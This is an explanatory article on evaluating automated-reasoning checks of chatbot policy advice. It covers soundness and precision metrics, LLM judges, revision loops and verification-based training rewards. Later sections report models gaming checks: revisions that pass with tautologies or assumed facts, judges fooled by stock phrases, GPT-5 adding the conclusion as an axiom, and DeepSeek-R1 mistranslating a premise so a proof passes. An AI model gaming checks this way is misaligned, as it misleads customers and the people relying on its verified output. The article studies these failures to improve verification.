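The first line should come from the formula rather than the chatbot's answer. Then, if the chatbot had written "apply whenever you like", the customer could see that the solver had tested something narrower. A "valid" verdict does not automatically include the line about what would change the answer, so the system has to run the check again with one fact altered, such as the application date. A heading like "This follows from our policy if these facts are right" would be more accurate than "valid".

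More detail does not always leave people better informed. Cauble surveyed people about a man with breathing difficulties who leaves his city on his doctor's advice to escape wildfire smoke. Of the 176 who read the IRS's written guidance, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the cost of the trip, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the tax assistant's questions. The law on his case is uncertain, so neither group was clearly wrong, but the format made a large difference. In another scenario, about a prize, the fuller guidance included irrelevant details that readers could mistake for relevant ones.

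Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies publish the complete decision trees behind their tools, and Cauble supports this. A company could also publish its encoded rules in plain language for advisers and consumer groups, and keep the customer's display short. If the display has room for only two items, it should probably show the facts, which the customer is often best placed to correct, and any unchecked statement that she might act on. An airline could test the display by asking customers afterwards which parts of the answer the system had checked.

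## Measuring the check, and revising advice until it passes

An airline that shows customers the word "valid" needs to know how often that verdict is wrong and how much correct advice the check holds back. Bayless and colleagues measured both for Amazon's system. Of the answers the system approved, 92.6% were right. This figure is easy to confuse with their main result, 99.2% "soundness", which is a different measure.

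### What the 99.2% measures

The test used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about long documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. The researchers kept 349 answers as correct and made most of the wrong ones by altering correct answers. They removed a necessary condition from 52, gave 103 the wrong conclusion for their conditions, and made four by merging contradictory answers. Another 14 questions had no answer in the documents. The total was 522 items, and the results cover 1,566 decisions, which is consistent with running each item three times. An automatic process had encoded the rules, and nobody had reviewed them.

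At the strictest setting, where all three translations have to support a claim, the results were as follows.

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 163 | 884 | 1,047 |
| Wrong answers | 13 | 506 | 519 |
| Total | 176 | 1,390 | 1,566 |

These counts give five different scores.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, the share of correct answers approved | 163 / 1,047 | 15.6% |
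| False-positive rate, the share of wrong answers approved | 13 / 519 | 2.5% |
| Precision, the share of approvals that were right | 163 / 176 | 92.6% |
| Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right | (163 + 506) / 1,566 | 42.7% |
| "Soundness" | 1 − 13 / 1,566 | 99.2% |

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. Bayless and colleagues instead define soundness as the percentage of all decisions that are not false approvals, and they count the 884 correct answers that the system failed to approve among those decisions. A checker that approves nothing therefore scores 100%. A checker that ignores the advice and approves one answer in 40 at random would approve about 13 of the 519 wrong answers, so its soundness would also be 99.2%. Readers could tell that it was useless only from its recall, which would be 2.5%.

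A later version of the paper acknowledges that the measure "rewards abstention" and needs to be read alongside recall. Its test set is slightly larger, at 563 items, each again run three times. LINC, one of the early research systems, has the highest soundness in that version, at 99.9%. It approved only one wrong answer, but it approved just 75 of 1,131 correct ones and could not reach a verdict in 696 of 1,689 decisions.

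Amazon's marketing refers to accuracy instead. The title of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) suggests that almost every decision is right. In the paper's table, accuracy at the strictest setting is 42.7%, and a checker that approved every answer would have scored 67%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the 99% figure to unambiguous translations. But at the strictest setting, the checker approved answers only when all the models supported the translation, and 7.4% of those approvals were still wrong.

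There are also too few false approvals to estimate their rate precisely. If the system made the same mistake each time it checked an item, the 13 false approvals could come from as few as five different answers.

### How far to trust one approval

The 7.4% applies to a test set in which a third of the answers were wrong. A real chatbot may be wrong much less often, or much more often on a difficult topic. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, then:

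`share of approvals that are wrong = (w × false-positive rate) / (w × false-positive rate + (1 − w) × recall)`

The next table applies this to 1,000 answers, using the false-positive rate of 2.5% and the recall of 15.6%.

| Advice that is wrong | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Approvals that are wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 140 | 1.8% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 78 | 13.9% | 98.7% |
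| 90% | 22.5 | 16 | 59% | 97.7% |

In the last row, most approvals are wrong even though soundness is still close to 98%. In the first row, an approval reduces the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to 1.8%, but only about 143 of the 1,000 answers are approved. For the other 857, the chance of an error rises only from 10% to 11.4%, so an application should not treat a missing approval as evidence that the advice is bad.

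This calculation assumes the two error rates stay the same when the mix of advice changes. They may change, because chatbots make different mistakes from the ones the researchers manufactured. The later version of the paper lists this as a limitation and suggests testing on errors that LLMs actually make. A company can estimate its own *w* by having people who know the policy grade a few hundred real answers.

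### Language-model judges

Bayless and colleagues gave the same task to LLM judges, which read the document, question and answer and then chose a verdict. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first version of the paper and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the later one.

| Version and checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Amazon's system, strictest setting | 15.6% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
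| First: Amazon's system, one translation | 31.7% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| First: three judges, unanimous | 29.0% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| First: Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning | 57.1% | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| Later: Amazon's system, strictest setting | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Later: Amazon's system, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Later: three judges, unanimous | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Later: Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |

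Amazon's strictest setting approved the smallest share of wrong answers in both versions, but its approvals were not necessarily much more reliable. In the first version, requiring three translations to agree cut false approvals from 22 to 13 but also cut correct approvals from 332 to 163, so the share of approvals that were wrong rose slightly. In the later version, that share fell. With so few false approvals, either change could be due to chance.

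The judges improved a lot between versions. Sonnet 4.5's approvals were about as reliable as those of Amazon's system in the first version, and it approved more than three times the share of correct answers. Anthropic released the two Claude models in February and September 2025, so even the later comparison is more than a year old. This table does not show that a solver is needed for reliable approvals, though the solver has other advantages, such as listing the rules behind its verdict.

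The judges in the table are hard to compare because they differ in how readily they approve answers, and a cautious checker will always let through fewer wrong answers than a lenient one. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies simulators written by LLMs rather than policies, therefore compares checkers at equal coverage. If its own conservative checker accepts 1,000 answers, the researchers count only the 1,000 answers the judge was most confident in. On 2,028 test pairs, 1.1% of the answers accepted by a judge based on Claude Haiku, a small model, were wrong, compared with 0.2% for the checker. A judge based on the larger Claude Sonnet did at least as well as the checker. When it decided for itself how many answers to accept, it accepted 94.1% with no errors, while the checker accepted 84.2%, though that difference may be chance.

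A checker's measured performance also depends on how it is graded. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic gates that block an AI agent's actions that would break an encoded rule. When an LLM judge and the researchers' rule-based checker disagreed, the judge was wrong about structural clauses in 30 of 77 cases, but it found 14 actions that broke clauses nobody had encoded. When the researchers added two missing clauses to the grading rules for a set of retail tasks, the measured violation rate with the gate in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, even though the gate had not changed.

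### What low recall costs

Bayless and colleagues accept low recall because they consider a false approval much more harmful than a needless rejection in regulated industries. A false approval could let a bank's chatbot wrongly tell customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest. If the check withholds approval, the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the customer to a support agent. The later version says that low recall increases deferrals rather than failures.

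It also explains why the researchers prefer soundness to precision. Their customers are companies whose chatbots have thousands of conversations a day, and such a company reasonably wants to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. But one of that company's own customers, looking at the word "valid", needs to know how likely this approval is to be wrong, and for that she needs the precision.

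Whether the strictest setting is worth using depends on the cost of a deferral. On the first test set, it gave nine fewer false approvals than a single translation, but it withheld approval from 169 more correct answers, or about 19 for each false approval it prevented. If only 10% of a chatbot's advice is wrong, the same error rates mean withholding approval from 84 correct answers for each false approval prevented. If a support agent spends five minutes on each of those answers, the company pays for seven hours of work to prevent one false approval. That might make sense for mortgage advice but probably not for questions about baggage.

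Some of the 884 rejections may not be errors by the strict standard of entailment. People chose the original answers by reading the documents in the ordinary way, and Wang and colleagues found that solvers neither prove nor disprove many conclusions that human readers would accept. In those cases a premise may be missing, but the customer still doesn't get her answer approved.

### An airline's policy after human review

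Better rules can raise recall without approving more wrong answers. Bayless and colleagues got this result on 62 test items after spending hours improving their rules for Ryanair's refund policy. Some of the items came directly from the policy, an LLM generated others, and three people wrote the rest.

| Encoded rules | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
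| After review | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

The paper prints a false-positive rate of 8.7% for the rules before review, but two out of 18 is 11.1%.

After the review, soundness and precision were both 100%, but the test included only 18 wrong answers, too few to support much confidence in those figures. If the system's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it approves none of the 18 is (1 − *f*)¹⁸. That chance is 63% at the benchmark's rate of 2.5%, and still 12% at the pre-review rate of 11.1%. It falls below one in 20, the usual threshold for a surprising result, only if *f* is above about 15%.

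The evidence is weaker still for questions the reviewers had not seen, which made up about a third of the tests. If that share also held for the wrong answers, six of them were answers to new questions, and a check that approved none of those six could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39%. As with sampling translations, showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 wrong answers with no false approvals.

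The increase in recall is better supported, because the system approved nine more of the 44 correct answers. The review helped partly by settling exceptions such as denied boarding. The system still withheld approval from more than half of the correct advice.

### Revising an answer until it passes

A company can send a rejected answer back to the chatbot with the solver's feedback. In Bayless and colleagues' experiments, it works like this:

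1. The system checks an answer. If the verdict is "valid", the process stops.
2. Otherwise, an LLM receives the question, the answer, the source document and the feedback, such as a scenario in which the claim is false.
3. It writes a new answer, which the system checks in the same way.
4. The process repeats until an answer passes or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The researchers tried this with six businesses' policies that people had already helped to refine. The share of answers that the system classified as valid rose from 10.8% to 43.9% in three rounds. The later version of the paper gives 9% and 46%, and also shows how often revised answers passed within five rounds, broken down by their original result.

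| Original result | Approved within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translation | 40.0% |
| Ambiguous translation | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Revising the advice works best when the solver has found a specific problem in it, such as a missing condition. Rewording the advice does little when the vocabulary lacks a predicate or has two predicates for the same thing. In those cases, Bayless and colleagues recommend revising the encoded rules instead.

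These percentages count answers that passed the check, some of which may be wrong. On the benchmark, the researchers compared several checkers by letting each one guide up to ten revisions. They also counted how many of the 14 questions that the documents don't answer ended with an approved answer.

| Checker giving the feedback | Approved before revision | After one round | After ten rounds | Approved among the 14 |
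|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three LLM judges, unanimous | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |

The single judge approved nearly every answer after one revision, and by the end it had approved answers to all 14 unanswerable questions. Amazon's system was much harder to satisfy. This is good evidence in its favour, because human annotators had identified those 14 questions as unanswerable independently of any checker.

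After ten rounds, Amazon's system had approved 123 of the 522 answers, but other judges disputed many of them. The paper reports a soundness of 89.9% when the three unanimous judges served as the answer key, and 93.9% when another LLM method did. Soundness is calculated over all 522 answers, so these figures mean that the three judges rejected about 53 of the 123 approved answers (43%), and the other method rejected about 32 (26%).

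These disputes do not establish how many of the 123 were wrong. People would have to grade the revised answers to find out. The unanimous judges had failed to approve 71% of the correct answers in the main test. LLM judges can also be far too strict about policies. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged 77% of 207 cases as policy violations, while two human annotators found violations in only 20%.

### How an answer can pass without improving

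Suppose a chatbot writes, "Your flight left six hours late, so you can get a refund." The airline's rules also require that the passenger didn't take the flight, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The feedback contains one scenario in which she flew and one in which she didn't. The best revision adds "if you didn't take it". The LLM could also write "since you didn't take it", which states an assumption from one scenario as a fact about the passenger. The solver would approve both revisions, but the second is bad advice if she did fly.

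The LLM could even write, "You can get a refund if you are eligible for one." This passes because the premise and the claim are the same formula. Amazon's system warns developers when a premise or a claim is always true regardless of the rules, but neither is always true here. A developer could catch such answers with one more query that tests whether the claim follows from the premises *without* the rules. If it does, the passenger learns nothing about the policy from the answer.

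Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. If a wrong answer had an independent 2.5% chance of approval each time, it would pass at least one of 11 checks (the original and ten revisions) 24% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and many revisions correct the error. But the 2.5% describes answers that nobody had revised to pass the check, so a company cannot assume that it applies to revised ones.

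Several precautions would help. The system can extract the passenger's facts from her message before revision starts, and let revised answers add conditions but no new facts about her. It can limit the number of revisions and pass unresolved cases to a person. It should check the exact text that the customer will receive. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which tests whether a model's output follows its instructions, 23 wrong outputs passed because GPT-4.1 altered the text it should have copied to the checker. People should also grade a separate sample of revised answers, which may have a different error rate from answers that passed the first time.

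### Verified law as a training reward

Revision changes one answer at a time, but a developer can also use the results of checks to train the model to produce output that passes more often. *Closing the Loop* (April 2026) proposes this for models that translate laws into code. It would use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and is trained to make the highly rewarded ones more likely.

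1. Legal experts encode a small set of provisions, which serve as the starting examples.
2. The model writes several candidate programs for each new provision.
3. A small checking program, which contains no language model, tests whether each candidate is well formed and uses an SMT solver to test conditions such as "the tax is never negative". It also runs worked examples from legal commentaries.
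4. A candidate gets full marks if it is well formed and passes the tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails, and nothing if it is not well formed.
5. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each candidate with the others for the same provision.
6. Experts examine the provisions on which results are mixed or uncertain, and their corrections become new examples and tests.

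In step 5, each candidate's score is its *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

`advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group`

The parental-leave rule in AWS's documentation, which requires more than 12 months of service, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose partial credit is worth 0.5 and the tests cover two employees, one with 18 months of service who should qualify and one with six months who should not.

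| Candidate's condition | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | 1 | +0.90 |
| At least 12 months | 1 | +0.90 |
| More than 24 months | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Not well formed | 0 | −1.51 |

Training would encourage the first two candidates equally, although the second wrongly grants leave to someone with exactly 12 months. The model would learn to fit the formulas and tests, which here do not fully capture the rule. A test with an employee at exactly 12 months would distinguish the two candidates, but someone would have to think of that case and know the right answer.

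*Closing the Loop* calls the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because training cannot reward a program that the checker does not certify. This is a real advantage over an LLM judge, which can be swayed by stock phrases that have no effect on an SMT solver. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such rewards, reports that adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase can make LLM judges accept wrong answers. The average false-positive rate for such tricks was 81% with Llama-3-70B and 6% with OpenAI's o1. The review also cites a finding that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes, so adding more LLM judges would not help much.

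The checker can certify a program that encodes the wrong rule. *Closing the Loop* calls this the "specification gap" and proposes narrowing it with worked examples, automatically generated tests, and code printed beside the statute for experts to compare. Generated tests can find inputs near a boundary such as 12 months, but someone still has to work out the correct result from the law. The paper also proposes translating each program back into ordinary language and scoring how well the translation matches the statute, but this can miss small changes in meaning.

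During training, that faithfulness score can change only the size of a reward, while the checker's verdict determines whether the reward is positive or negative. The proposal also discards groups in which every candidate passes, so once a model consistently produced the same mistaken rule and passed, it would get no training signal to correct the mistake.

Nobody has tested the complete proposal. *Closing the Loop* cites Amazon's 99% soundness as evidence that the translation step is feasible, but a system that translated almost nothing would score just as high. The paper also cites success in mathematics, where programs check proofs written by AI. But in mathematics, people can often agree on a formal statement of the problem before the search for a proof begins, whereas in this proposal the model writes the formal statement of the law.

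### Do models exploit the gap without such training?

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested whether models write unfaithful formulas to make a proof succeed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 worked on 303 logic problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Each model could revise its work up to three times after an error message. In some runs the researchers told the model which answer to prove, whether or not it was right, and in others they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

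When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When it was free to choose its answer, 94% to 98% of its "true" and "false" conclusions were right. An LLM judge examined 124 wrong conclusions from these single-step runs and classified 29 as based on unfaithful formulas. The share was larger when the researchers had given the hint (35%, or 17 cases) than when they had not (16%, or 12 cases), but both counts are small.

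The results were worse when the researchers fixed the formulas before asking for a proof. GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers analysed 105 of these, and in 59 the model had added the conclusion as an axiom. It tended to add axioms after other attempts had failed. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without. Requiring an LLM to revise its advice until it passes creates similar pressure.

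One of DeepSeek-R1's proofs shows why checking the final answer may not be enough. The premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needed a rule linking the place to the event, but the model translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. The model noted in its written reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the conclusion was marked true in the answer key, so a reward based on the proof and the answer would have encouraged the mistranslation.

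The experiment did not train either model, so it cannot show how common such shortcuts would become if training rewarded them. The low rate in single-step runs is encouraging, but the researchers warn that their methods may have missed some unfaithful formulas. A test of the *Closing the Loop* proposal should therefore have lawyers compare random samples of passing programs, taken before and after training, with the statute. If the pass rate rises and the share of passing programs that are faithful to the statute falls, the model is learning to exploit the tests.

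### Changing the rules until the tests pass

In June 2026, AWS introduced a tool that revises the encoded rules instead of the advice. A customer supplies the rules, a source document and at least one test that pairs a piece of advice with its expected verdict. The tool proposes a change, runs the saved tests, and adjusts the change until the failing tests pass. A person then sees the old and new rules with the test results and decides whether to accept the change.

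AWS's example is a leave policy with four tests. Three pass, but the fourth fails because the system approves advice that a part-time employee with eight months of service qualifies for parental leave. The translation is correct, but one rule grants leave after six months without mentioning part-time work. Adding a rule that denies leave to part-time employees would contradict the existing rule in this case and produce the result "impossible", so the tool also has to change the existing rule.

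A change can pass all four tests and still be wrong. If the new rule excluded only part-time employees with less than nine months of service, it would give the expected result for the employee in the test but the wrong one for a colleague with ten months. AWS tells customers that they can "accept with confidence" if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. That assurance is too strong when the tool used the same tests to develop the change.

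AWS's fidelity report also gives two scores from 0 to 1, a coverage score for how much of the source document the rules cover and an accuracy score for how faithfully they represent it. AWS advises customers to compare the reports from before and after a change, because a lower accuracy score may mean the rules have drifted from the source. A person should read the changed rule beside the original sentence even if the score stays the same.

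The customer can also keep some tests away from the tool and run them only after it has finished. For the leave policy, these should include part-time employees with five, seven and ten months of service, and full-time employees on either side of the six-month limit. If the customer uses a failed test to correct the tool's proposal, they need a new test for the next round.
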